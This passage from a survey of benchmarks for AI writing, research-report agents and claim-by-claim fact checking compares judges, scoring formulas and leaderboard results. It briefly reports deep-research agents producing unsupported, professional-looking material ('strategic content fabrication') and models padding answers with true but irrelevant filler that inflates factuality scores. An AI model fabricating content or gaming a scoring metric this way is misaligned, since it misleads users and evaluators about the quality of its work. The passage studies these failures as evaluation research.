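Both models improved a great deal, but selection accounted for very little of the improvement. It added 0.03 to Qwen's score, about 3% of the total gain of 1.06, even though the same critic chose the examples and marked the results, which should have favoured the selected set. On LongBench-Write, which has different criteria, selection added 0.01 for one model and nothing for the other.

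The improvement from the full set looks real, since it also appeared on LongBench-Write. In the published version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the training answers. If it also wrote those in the first version, the two small models were learning to imitate the highest-scoring model in the test. Both scored just below its 8.55.

The training requests also came from the same 100 subdomains as WritingBench, and models drafted them in much the same way. Wu and colleagues report that training on the selected data raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score to 7.44, above GPT-4o's 6.81. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to write answers the critic scores highly on requests like those in WritingBench, but much weaker evidence that it writes better than GPT-4o.

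A more favourable reading is that the critic discarded half the data without hurting performance. But the March 2025 comparison did not include a model trained on a random half, which might have performed just as well. Chen and colleagues had already shown that a few hundred well-chosen examples could do nearly as well as thousands.

Another experiment gives a reason for caution about the critic's scores. Wu and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, including its reasoning. The trained model scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the literature requests in WritingBench (8.66 against 8.55), but lower on EQ-Bench, a separate test of fiction (82.5 against 85.0). The critic may have given higher scores for features of the trained model's writing that EQ-Bench did not reward, although the 0.11 difference on WritingBench could also be chance.

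### The leaderboard and its judge

The WritingBench leaderboard launched in April 2025 with scores out of 100. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, list scores for models of 2025 on the same scale, and their 78.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches the leaderboard. The five highest scores are:

- OpenAI's o3, 85.3
- DeepSeek-R1-0528, 83.2
- Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview), 83.1
- Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 81.5
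- LongWriter-Zero-32B, a model trained specially for writing, 80.3

All the scores fall within five points of one another, and second and third place are 0.1 apart. In the published paper, the standard deviation of a model's score over three samples reached 0.111 out of 10, or about one point on the 100-point scale used here, so a gap of 0.1 cannot show which of two models writes better. Models still scored higher on format criteria than on criteria overall. On the same requests, o3 scored 91.0 on format criteria and 85.2 on all criteria.

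Scores can differ by more when another team runs the benchmark. Inspect Evals had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer several subsets of 200 requests and mark its own answers. The average was 7.4, compared with 7.848 on the leaderboard, a gap of about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Claude's scores were lower than on the leaderboard in all four domains listed, so the mix of domains does not explain the gap. However, the sampled requests may have been harder than average.

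Sources disagree about which model judged the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues recommend Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and Inspect Evals names it as the judge behind the 7.848, but the published paper reports the same score, rounded to 7.85, as one given by the critic. Claude wrote the criteria and provided the critic's training marks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the top two places in that paper, with and without extended reasoning. It is sixth on the list compiled by Ren and colleagues, so any advantage it had was too small to keep it ahead of newer models.

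Changing the judge moves scores much more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74 out of 100 with the first critic, 56 with the second and 37 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge is the most likely cause of most of the drop, although the teams generated their own answers and the first score comes from the older set of requests. *Writer-R1* (2026) had several models mark the same answers, and one 7B writing model scored 0.614, 0.538 or 0.600 out of 1 depending on the judge.

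A stricter judge can separate models more clearly without changing their ranking. DeepSeek-R1 led Qwen-2.5-7B by 1.1 points out of 10 with the first critic and by 2.1 with the second, stricter one. A WritingBench score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which judge gave it.

### Testing judges on answers with a known order

With judges this far apart, testers need a way to tell which are reliable. Ren and colleagues built a test of judges, WEval, from answers whose order they could predict:

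1. A model adds five requirements to a writing request from a public chat log. They cover content, style, format and length.
2. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full request, and then answers versions with one, two, three and four of the requirements removed.
3. The judge ranks the five answers by how well they meet the full request.
4. A program compares this ranking with the expected one, in which the answer to the full request comes first and the answer to the most reduced request comes last.

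The test has 550 answers of each of the five types. The conference version of *From Coarse to Fine* calls the benchmark W²Bench and covers seven types of requirement instead of four.

Ren and colleagues also trained their own judge, a reward model, whose scores are used to train other models. Each training example is a pair of answers, one written for the full request and one for a reduced version. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises the loss −log σ(r_full − r_reduced), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the full answer scores 2 points higher and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training pushes the model to score the full answer higher.

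| Judge | Kendall's τ | Rankings exactly as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-Critic-7B | 0.806 | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge | 0.854 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to judge | 0.936 | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' reward model (7B) | 0.946 | 78.0% |
| Human annotators | 0.957 | 79.4% |

With a τ of 0.946, the reward model ordered about 97% of pairs as expected, matching a judge ten times its size. Writing-Critic-7B did worse than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size that had no training as a judge. It may be the WritingBench critic, although Ren and colleagues do not identify it.

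The reward model had an advantage in this test because it learned from pairs made by the same method of removing requirements. It still came first when Ren and colleagues rebuilt the test using answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with τ values of 0.925 and 0.912. The expected order may be wrong in places, since a model can by chance meet a requirement that the researchers removed. That might be one reason the human annotators reproduced the order exactly in only four out of five cases.

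WEval tests whether a judge notices missed instructions, which is narrower than judging good writing. In one example from the paper, two answers break the length limit, and one of them also lacks a rhetorical question, numbered points and a required closing sentence. A judge looking for fluency and coherence might rate them equally. But an answer can meet every requirement and still contain shallow analysis or false claims, and a judge that overlooked these flaws would not lose marks on WEval.

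Ren and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers. Its WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 64.4, compared with 62.1 when an ordinary Qwen model acted as the judge. It also won more often on Arena-Write, a test of 100 real writing tasks in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of six strong models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the WritingBench score to 59.4 but lowered the Arena-Write win rate from 21.5% to 16.5%.

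## Scoring coverage and analytical depth in research reports

A report can follow every instruction and still leave out half the subject or draw no conclusions from its facts. Tests for research reports therefore score both coverage and analytical depth. Definitions of both vary between tests, and the choice of definition can change how the same reports rank.

### DeepResearch Bench

Several later tests build on the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). To make the topics reflect real demand, the researchers started from 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search. A model kept the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, and sorted them into 22 fields. Specialists with more than five years' experience proposed the 100 tasks in the same mix of fields, half in Chinese and half in English.

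A model judge produces the report-quality score, RACE, by rating comprehensiveness (coverage of the key areas), insight (analysis of causes, effects and trends), instruction following and readability. A separate measure, FACT, checks whether cited pages support the report's statements.

The judge sets the weights of the four dimensions for each task. In its instructions, an example request to assess the case for building electric-car charging stations in the suburbs gives insight a weight of 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15. The judge then writes weighted criteria within each dimension. For a request about how remote work affects commercial property in large US cities, the example criteria for comprehensiveness include the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (0.20) and the differences between cities (0.15).

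When the judge marked reports one at a time, it tended to give them all high marks. Du and colleagues therefore show it each report alongside a reference report on the same task. The judge marks both reports from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted marks add up to a total T for the report under test and a total R for the reference, and the final score is 100 × T / (T + R).

If the reference gets 9 out of 10, a report marked 8 scores 100 × 8 / 17 = 47.1, a report marked 9 scores 50, and a report marked 10 scores only 52.6. Even a report with half the reference's mark, 4.5, scores 33.3. Good reports therefore score within a narrow range, where a gap of two or three points can represent a full mark out of ten. The highest possible score also depends on the reference's mark, and would be 58.8 if the reference got 7.

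The references are reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in April 2025. A score near 50 therefore means that the judge thought a report about as good as Gemini's work at that time, which does not guarantee that a specialist would find it useful. Gemini scored 48.88 in the original results, roughly what one would expect when it is compared with its own reports. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 and Perplexity's 42.25.

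Newer agents have passed 50, but they may not be able to score much higher. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), a paper by the Chinese delivery company Meituan on its own research agent, reproduces the official leaderboard of September 2026. The leader had 55.99, which requires a total about 27% higher than the reference's. No mark can exceed 10, so the references can hardly have averaged much above 8. If they averaged 7.5, the highest possible score would be 57.1. The judge may also give the reference lower marks when comparing it with a stronger report, which would raise the highest possible score.

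RACE is also limited in how well it can measure insight. Before the judge reads a report, a model removes the citations and reference list, because long citation formats interfered with the scoring. Without the sources, the judge has little chance of distinguishing a well-supported explanation from an invented one.

### Four ways to define depth

RACE leaves the meaning of depth largely to the judge, which writes the criteria. Other tests define it more narrowly or differently. To compare them, suppose a report on remote work and commercial property contains this passage: "Office vacancies rose slowly at first because most tenants had signed leases of several years. Vacancies will keep rising as those leases expire."

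The table shows how four tests might treat the passage. The DR3-Eval scale is real, but the other three criteria are invented in the style of their tests.

| Test | Depth criterion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DR3-Eval | Whole report from 1 to 10, where 6 is shallow and 7 has some depth | Perhaps a 7 instead of a 6 |
| ResearchRubrics | Explains why vacancies lagged behind the fall in office attendance (weight +4) | Satisfied, 4 points |
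| DeepResearch Bench II | Concludes that vacancies will peak once leases signed before 2020 have expired | Fails, as the passage predicts no peak |
| DRBench Pro | Covers the relationship between remote work and office leases | Satisfied, with credit that depends on related criteria |

#### An impression on a scale

In *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), agents write reports from a user's files and a fixed collection of web pages. GPT-5.1 is given the question and the report and scores depth as a whole number from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to be harsh and to look for superficiality, missing evidence and weak reasoning. A report that only lists facts gets 1 or 2. The instructions describe an 8 as rare, a 9 as very rare and a 10 as a score to almost never give.

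This method needs no task-specific criteria, and the judge can reward unexpected insights. But the judge did not spread out its depth marks as instructed. On a 100-point scale, the eight models' average depth marks ranged from 57.6 to 72.1, while their factual accuracy ranged from 41.9 to 87.0.

The depth marks also barely changed when reports missed more of the evidence. Xie and colleagues enlarged the collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens by adding misleading and irrelevant pages. Claude Sonnet 4's reports then contained 41.8% of the key points from the collection, down from 55.3%, yet their depth mark rose slightly, from 70.7 to 72.0. The higher mark isn't necessarily an error, since an agent can reason well from fewer facts. But the judge has no list of what a report should contain, so it can't easily notice thin research.

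#### Criteria written by people

The 2,593 criteria in ResearchRubrics fall into six groups, and the one closest to analytical depth is synthesis of information. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that a summary of several renewable energy studies should identify overarching trends and draw integrated conclusions. The judge can also award half credit, so the report on commercial property might earn 2 of the 4 points in the table if it mentioned long leases without connecting them to vacancies.

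Missing synthesis and unmet implicit requirements together made up 45–50% of the failures of the three agents tested in 2025. The agents did much better at finding the requested facts and writing clearly. The people who wrote the criteria had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and worked on subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each request. Calling the criteria "expert-written" therefore means less here than it would if a panel of economists or doctors had written them.

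#### Facts and inferences from expert articles

DeepResearch Bench II, a 2026 successor by largely the same team as the first, takes its criteria from existing articles by experts. Its 132 tasks have 9,430 criteria, an average of 71 each. Software extracted the criteria and people revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Each criterion covers information recall, analysis or presentation, according to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*.

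A criterion passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match. Agents may not use the source article, and a criterion scores −1 if the sentence that satisfies it cites that article. The overall score is the share of criteria passed, averaged over tasks.

Depth is much easier to check when the judge looks for a particular conclusion than when the judge relies on an impression. But like a reference report, this method ties depth to one expert's reasoning, so an equally good but different explanation gets no credit.

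#### Linked knowledge

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) define coverage as a tree of related facts. They started from 48 Wikipedia topics and followed links up to three steps from each, keeping those that a model considered useful for research. Each of the 144 cases takes ten branches from one tree, and a model writes a research request to fit them. The agent sees only this request. Every link between two subjects becomes a criterion, for a total of 44,102, or about 306 per case.

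For the commercial property example, a chain might run from remote work to office leases, from there to property values, and then to city tax revenue. The judge decides whether the report covers each link, and a partly covered link counts as uncovered. A program then works through the tree from its tips to its root and calculates two scores:

- **Breadth** gives the ten branches equal weight. Covering a distant link can partly make up for missing a nearer one.
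- **Depth** gives more weight to the branches that the report developed best. A missing link reduces the credit for everything beyond it but does not cancel it.

Suppose two reports each satisfy 30 criteria. One covers all ten branches shallowly, while the other follows two branches to their ends. A simple count gives them the same score, but the first should score higher on breadth and the second on depth. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of breadth and depth (the square root of their product), which penalises imbalance. A breadth of 81% and a depth of 25% give 45%, compared with an ordinary average of 53%.

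An agent can rank differently on depth and breadth. Of the 16 tested, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research came third on depth and eleventh on breadth. Claude Opus 5 led on both, with 61.91% for depth and 53.09% for breadth, and had the highest overall coverage at 57.04%.

Depth in this sense is how far a report follows a chain of related subjects. It doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a report could cover every link in a chain and never draw a conclusion from them. Because the criteria come from Wikipedia, searching it probably also raises scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% when Huang and colleagues ran it in a framework that searched only a saved copy of Wikipedia, though the framework also changed how the model worked.

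### Comparing reports as well as marking them

All four tests score each report on its own. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that two reports can satisfy the same criteria and still differ in usefulness. In its example, two reports respond to a request to assess Japan's market for elderly consumers from 2020 to 2050. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and shows that the forecast depends on assumptions about income and spending. The other divides older people into groups by age, income and living arrangements, and identifies services that each group might buy.

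Two reports could both pass a check on whether they state the assumptions behind their figures, even if one analysis is more helpful to the reader. Pairwise comparison directly assesses which analysis helps more, and it can also give credit for an approach that the criteria writers had not foreseen. However, one report can beat another while both leave out something essential.

CompareDR evaluates reports individually and in pairs on 40 tasks taken from DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics. It uses 1,099 criteria that people reviewed and fixed before marking began. Of these, 776 apply to one report at a time and mostly check whether it did what the request asked. The other 323, including every criterion on reasoning and synthesis, apply to pairs of reports.

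For each pair of reports, a model finds the passages where they differ and links each report's conclusions to the evidence behind them. If an important claim looks doubtful, another model checks the cited page. The judge then compares the reports twice, with the order swapped, on a five-level scale from clearly worse to clearly better. The combined method matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs.

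With nine agents and 40 tasks, pairwise scoring requires 2,880 comparisons, because each of the 1,440 pairs is compared in both orders. A report's pairwise score also depends on the other reports in the pool, so adding a strong tenth agent could lower the other agents' scores. Some of the researchers work at Meituan, whose LongCat agent is among the nine, although the fixed criteria limit how much this could influence the results.

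### Where the reports fail

A total score doesn't show why a report fell short. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classifies the faults in about 1,000 reports. The reports respond to tasks from DeepResearch Bench, to which seven specialists had added detail on matters such as length, scope and format.

Five language models examined the agents' work and named the faults they found. Merging similar names and dropping rare ones left 51. Three human experts then marked samples, discussed their disagreements and refined the list to 14 types in three groups. To check the list, the team examined 36 runs by two agents that had not been used to build it, and found no new types.

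More than 39% of the faults were in generation, the writing of the report. A common one was writing unsupported material that looks professional, which the team calls strategic content fabrication. Retrieval faults, such as failing to combine evidence or check facts, made up more than 32%. The remaining faults, less than 29%, were in reasoning and included misunderstanding the task and planning badly.

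The OPPO team also counted each agent's faults and converted them to scores with the formula 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°), where E is the number of faults in a group over the 100 tasks. Working back from the scores gives 87 generation faults for Kimi K2 and 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Their RACE scores differed by only 2.7 points, at 48.28 and 50.95. RACE's narrow scale explains part of this small gap, and the removal of citations before marking probably explains more.

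The team also wrote 419 checklist items, three to five per task. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the lowest RACE score of the 13 entries, 30.06, but the second-highest share of checklist items passed, 67.54%. Gemini came first on RACE and fourth on the checklist. An agent can evidently meet most of the requirements in a detailed request and still write a report that scores poorly against the reference.

### Scores in late 2026

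*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the fullest comparison by dimension. Meituan ran its own research agent alongside those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which used Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 respectively. GPT-5.5 was the judge for both versions of DeepResearch Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics.

| Test and dimension | LongCat | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
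|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepResearch Bench** | 55.25 | 53.43 | 54.95 | 50.21 |
| Comprehensiveness | 56.21 | 53.71 | 55.41 | 49.47 |
| Insight | 56.48 | 53.87 | 55.82 | 50.73 |
| Instruction following | 55.18 | 53.59 | 54.99 | 50.88 |
| Readability | 49.96 | 51.35 | 51.51 | 49.28 |
| **DeepResearch Bench II** | 51.35 | 48.18 | 47.16 | 46.72 |
| Information recall | 46.42 | 44.37 | 41.97 | 41.75 |
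| Analysis | 60.69 | 51.15 | 52.26 | 51.28 |
| Presentation | 83.13 | 81.02 | 86.98 | 84.81 |
| **ResearchRubrics** | 79.83 | 72.91 | 74.21 | 64.92 |
| Explicit requirements | 86.97 | 79.64 | 83.57 | 76.36 |
| Implicit requirements | 79.52 | 70.57 | 70.36 | 60.25 |
| Synthesis | 78.92 | 70.29 | 69.14 | 60.41 |
| Citation quality | 65.00 | 67.27 | 64.43 | 32.71 |

LongCat leads overall on all three tests, but its lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is only 0.30 points. LongCat's developer ran the comparison, and the number of reports scored varied between agents. Two other entries on the official leaderboard scored higher than LongCat.

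The gap between agents depends heavily on the test. LongCat beats Gemini by 5.75 points for insight on DeepResearch Bench, by 9.41 for analysis on its successor, and by 18.51 for synthesis on ResearchRubrics. On Meituan's own unpublished test, the gap in analysis was 52 points. All of these scores are meant to measure something like depth, so saying that one agent is "18 points deeper" means little without naming the test.

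Every agent scored higher on analysis than on information recall in DeepResearch Bench II. It may be easier for agents to reach an expert's conclusions than to find the same facts. The gap may also arise because a judge can accept an inference in different words but needs a number to match. The overall scores are close to the recall scores, which suggests that most of the criteria are about facts.

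Readability has hardly improved. The four agents score between 49 and 52, which means the judge rated their writing about as readable as Gemini's from April 2025. The LongCat team acknowledges that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. Removing the editing step from its agent lowered the score on a subset of DeepResearch Bench II by only 0.08 points, from 48.68 to 48.60, while simplifying the planning step lowered it by 4.03 points. The score therefore depends much more on planning for broad coverage than on later editing.

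### What a change of judge does

The official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard now uses GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still lists the 2025 agents, so comparing their old and new scores shows the effect of the switch.

| Agent of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 43.05 |
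| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 41.22 |

The order is the same, but every agent's score rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points. If a developer scored a new agent with GPT-5.5 and compared it with the scores published in 2025, the agent would appear about a point better than it was, a difference more than three times LongCat's lead over ChatGPT.

Scoring against a reference report reduces the effect of a stricter judge. A report marked 8 against a reference marked 9 scores 47.1. If a stricter judge cut both marks by a fifth, to 6.4 and 7.2, the score would stay the same. If the judge instead took two marks off each, the score would fall to 46.2. In tests without a reference, a stricter judge lowers every score directly.

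Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the two judges in *FinReasoning*, a test of financial analysis, differed in strictness even though their scores had a correlation of 0.94. They use the scores mainly to rank models rather than to measure absolute quality. Xie and colleagues replaced their judge with three others and got nearly the same ranking of six models, with an average Spearman's ρ of 0.924. They attribute the small changes to judges favouring models from their own family. Rankings within one paper are therefore fairly reliable, but scores from papers with different judges are not directly comparable.

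Small changes in the scoring rule can affect whether an agent appears to have improved. In 2025, Gemini's agent scored 67.7% on ResearchRubrics with half credit allowed and 61.5% without it. The LongCat team allowed no half credit and gave the 2026 version 64.92, which looks like a decline from the first score but an improvement on the second. The second comparison is fairer because neither score includes half credit, although the team did not score every task for every agent.

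### The case for expert criteria and its limits

Fixed criteria written by people avoid some of these problems. Every agent is scored on the same list, and anyone can read a criterion and object to it. A failed criterion also shows developers what to fix. The LongCat team, for example, could see that its agent's report on managing investment portfolios had left out two required topics, Treynor and CPPI.

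People also seem hard to replace for writing scoring criteria. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with extra explanation and examples, the judges agreed with human markers much less often. Adding short examples to the original criteria improved agreement slightly. The researchers suggest that the model's additions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria.

Writing criteria for each request takes a lot of work. ResearchRubrics took more than an hour per criterion, including the writing of the requests. DeepResearch Bench II needed about two and a half minutes of expert review per criterion, because software extracted a first version from existing articles. Zhu and colleagues reduced the work per question by using one rubric for all their questions that require analysis. Its 12 indicators include a complete causal chain, a comparative perspective and balanced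 arguments. Like HelloBench's checklists, it cannot cover details specific to one request, such as which comparisons matter for a particular company.

Criteria also go out of date. A 2025 rubric that rewards recommending a certain laptop will penalise a better recommendation in 2027. This is most likely with requests about current events and consumer choices, which ResearchRubrics includes. Putting a date limit in the request keeps the criteria valid, as when DeepResearch Bench II asks for investment methods published up to April 2024, but the test then no longer shows how well an agent handles recent information. The trees in DRBench Pro are easier to renew because models do most of the building.

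The most serious objection to rubrics is that they can miss insights their writers did not foresee. In the invented example from earlier, report B explains why its sources conflict, and report C makes 180 true claims with little analysis. If the rubric's writer did not know about the conflict, B gets no credit for its best passage, while C's facts satisfy many criteria. Longer reports tended to score higher on ResearchRubrics, with correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects useful content, but they note that only an experiment that varied length and kept the information constant could settle the question.

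Letting a model write the criteria after it has seen the reports would allow them to cover insights that nobody foresaw. OpenRS, a method that *CompareDR* uses as a baseline, generates criteria from the differences between two reports. But the criteria then change with every pair, so agents that are not compared directly are judged by different standards. CompareDR keeps its criteria fixed and words the ones for comparing pairs broadly enough to allow for different approaches, which leaves the judge to recognise good ideas on its own.

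## Checking facts and citations claim by claim

A well-constructed argument can still rest on false claims. Claim checking looks for them by testing each statement against outside evidence.

Suppose a report says: "Northport taxed sugary drinks in 2019. It raised $4 million in the first year, which the city spent on schools." Checking this invented passage takes five steps:

1. **Split the text.** A model lists the claims: Northport taxed sugary drinks in 2019, it raised $4 million in the first year, and the city spent the money on schools.
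2. **Make each claim stand alone.** Nobody can check "it raised $4 million" without knowing what "it" is, so a model rewrites the claim as "Northport's tax on sugary drinks raised $4 million in its first year".
3. **Find evidence.** The program looks in a fixed source, such as Wikipedia, or searches the web.
4. **Give a verdict.** A model reads the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported.
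5. **Add up.** If the evidence supports two of the three claims, the passage has a factual precision of 67%.

A mistake at any step affects the score. The main tools differ mostly in what they treat as a claim and where they look for evidence.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early tool, checked AI-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. It used biographies because they contain specific statements that few people would dispute. It split sentences into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones.

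Human checkers found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of Perplexity's, the only one of the three that searched the web. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its best variant came within two percentage points of the human result for each system. It was less reliable on single facts, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average.

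FActScore checks each biography against only one Wikipedia page. If a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty names the director of one of his films, that fact may appear on the film's page but not on Flaherty's, and FActScore then marks it unsupported. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared fact-checking tools, including FActScore, with annotators who could search the whole internet. FActScore matched the annotators' majority verdict on 70% of 786 facts.

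SAFE, from 2024, matched it on 84%. SAFE searches Google instead of Wikipedia, by default five times per claim. It also rewrites each claim to stand alone and discards those it judges irrelevant. In the comparison, SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per text, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost about two cents.

Both tools treat every statement as checkable, which doesn't suit most writing. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracts claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". The paper's own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe real-world events or states with the details of time and place needed to check them. The model that extracts the claims also reads the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with names in the same step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and judges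 it from up to ten results.

Three people compared the lists of claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore, choosing the one with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore extracted about 3 claims to check per 100 sentences of short stories, compared with 231 per 100 sentences of non-fiction.

VeriScore is still in common use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in long answers, uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is an attempt to make it faster. The original version was also expensive, at $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each.

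### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Min and colleagues illustrate the limits of precision with a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

SAFE added a rough measure of factual recall. The tester chooses a number K, and any text with at least K supported claims gets full marks for recall. If a text contains N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

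- precision P = S / N
- recall at K, written R, = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. The table gives scores for the three invented reports, assuming that the checker marks all their true claims, and no others, as supported.

| Invented report | True claims / all claims | Precision | F1 at K = 40 | F1 at K = 50 | F1 at K = 100 |
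|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| B | 57 / 60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| C | 180 / 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

B beats C at K = 50 but loses to it at K = 100. Raising K from 40 to 100 reverses the whole ranking of the same reports. Choosing K therefore means deciding how long an answer should be, or at least how many facts it should contain. For a 3,000-word report, K = 100 corresponds to one supported fact every 30 words, and K = 40 to one every 75.

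SAFE bases K on the lengths that people prefer. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a test of false statements by language models, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. If A, B and C were the only texts tested, K would be 60, and B would beat C by 0.950 to 0.947. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which would be 57 here and would widen B's lead by raising its score to 0.974.

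With either median, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same biographies with the values of K that different groups of models would produce. K ranged from 5 to 29, and a small Llama model's F1 fell from 0.44 at the lowest K to 0.33 at the highest. The lowest K came from a group that included five versions of a model whose biographies were about three words long.

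The models ranked in the same order at every K, probably because all of them except the three-word model made similar numbers of claims. K matters more when lengths vary as much as they do between A and C.

Song and colleagues point out that F1 at K favours longer outputs. If most models pad their answers, the median rises and a short, direct answer loses marks for recall. In their results, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 on average, while a later version that wrote about half as many sentences scored 43.5.

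### Longer answers contain more errors

F1 at K rewards a model for adding claims until it reaches K, so it matters whether the added claims are as accurate as the first ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, changing only the requested length.

They also built their own checker, which looks at Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. It matched the annotators on 89% of facts, more than SAFE did, at about a seventh of the cost.

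Precision fell slightly as the texts grew from 100 to 500 words, from 94.5% to 90.5% for biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for other subjects. If the first 100 words of a long biography were as accurate as a 100-word one, the remaining 400 words were about 89.5% accurate. The longer texts contained more errors but also many more true facts.

The researchers then used the biographies to test three explanations for the drop.

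An unsupported fact was slightly more likely to be followed by another unsupported fact, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not extend past the next fact. Zhao and colleagues also inserted a mistake into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left unchanged.

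GPT-4o wrote 200 words on a person's career after a section on the person's early life. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

**The model runs out of reliable knowledge.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers combined the results so that both arrangements covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 points higher when the model wrote about two topics.

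The results favour the third explanation, although the evidence is indirect because nobody can list what GPT-4o knows. Some of the drop could also come from the checker, which may fail to find evidence for facts that are true but obscure, and such facts are more likely to appear late in a long text.

The study covers one model and texts of up to 500 words, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect in a 5,000-word report. A deep research agent looks facts up, so it may not run out of them as quickly. But search did not remove the problem in 2023, when Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's precision also dropped sharply for lesser-known people.

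### Supported claims that add nothing

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual. None of the published results reproduced in full. When the researchers applied all five methods to the same model, none clearly improved on the untrained version. They scored the long answers with VeriScore. They also examined how reliable its scores were, and found another way for a text to gain supported claims.

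When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do in general, such as considering the climate. VeriScore counted these general claims as supported because they are true. In another biography, it counted two nearly identical statements that a person was a community leader as two supported claims. A training reward that credits every supported claim can therefore encourage filler.

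To measure the effect, the researchers had a model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, and gave credit only for relevant ones. Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests for the models that answered at length.

On the general requests, one trained model had the highest F1 before filler was filtered out, at 0.626 against 0.615 for the untrained model. After filtering, it scored 0.489 against the untrained model's 0.500. Filtering changed which model appeared to lead, but neither gap was statistically significant.

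Two of the researchers also labelled the same 300 claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims (κ = 0.50), and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of those (κ = 0.65). VeriScore's figure is higher partly because it excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting claims it should have accepted. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its precision scores are more likely to be too low than too high. The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The annotators confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are an upper limit on the effect of filler.

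### Unsupported does not mean false

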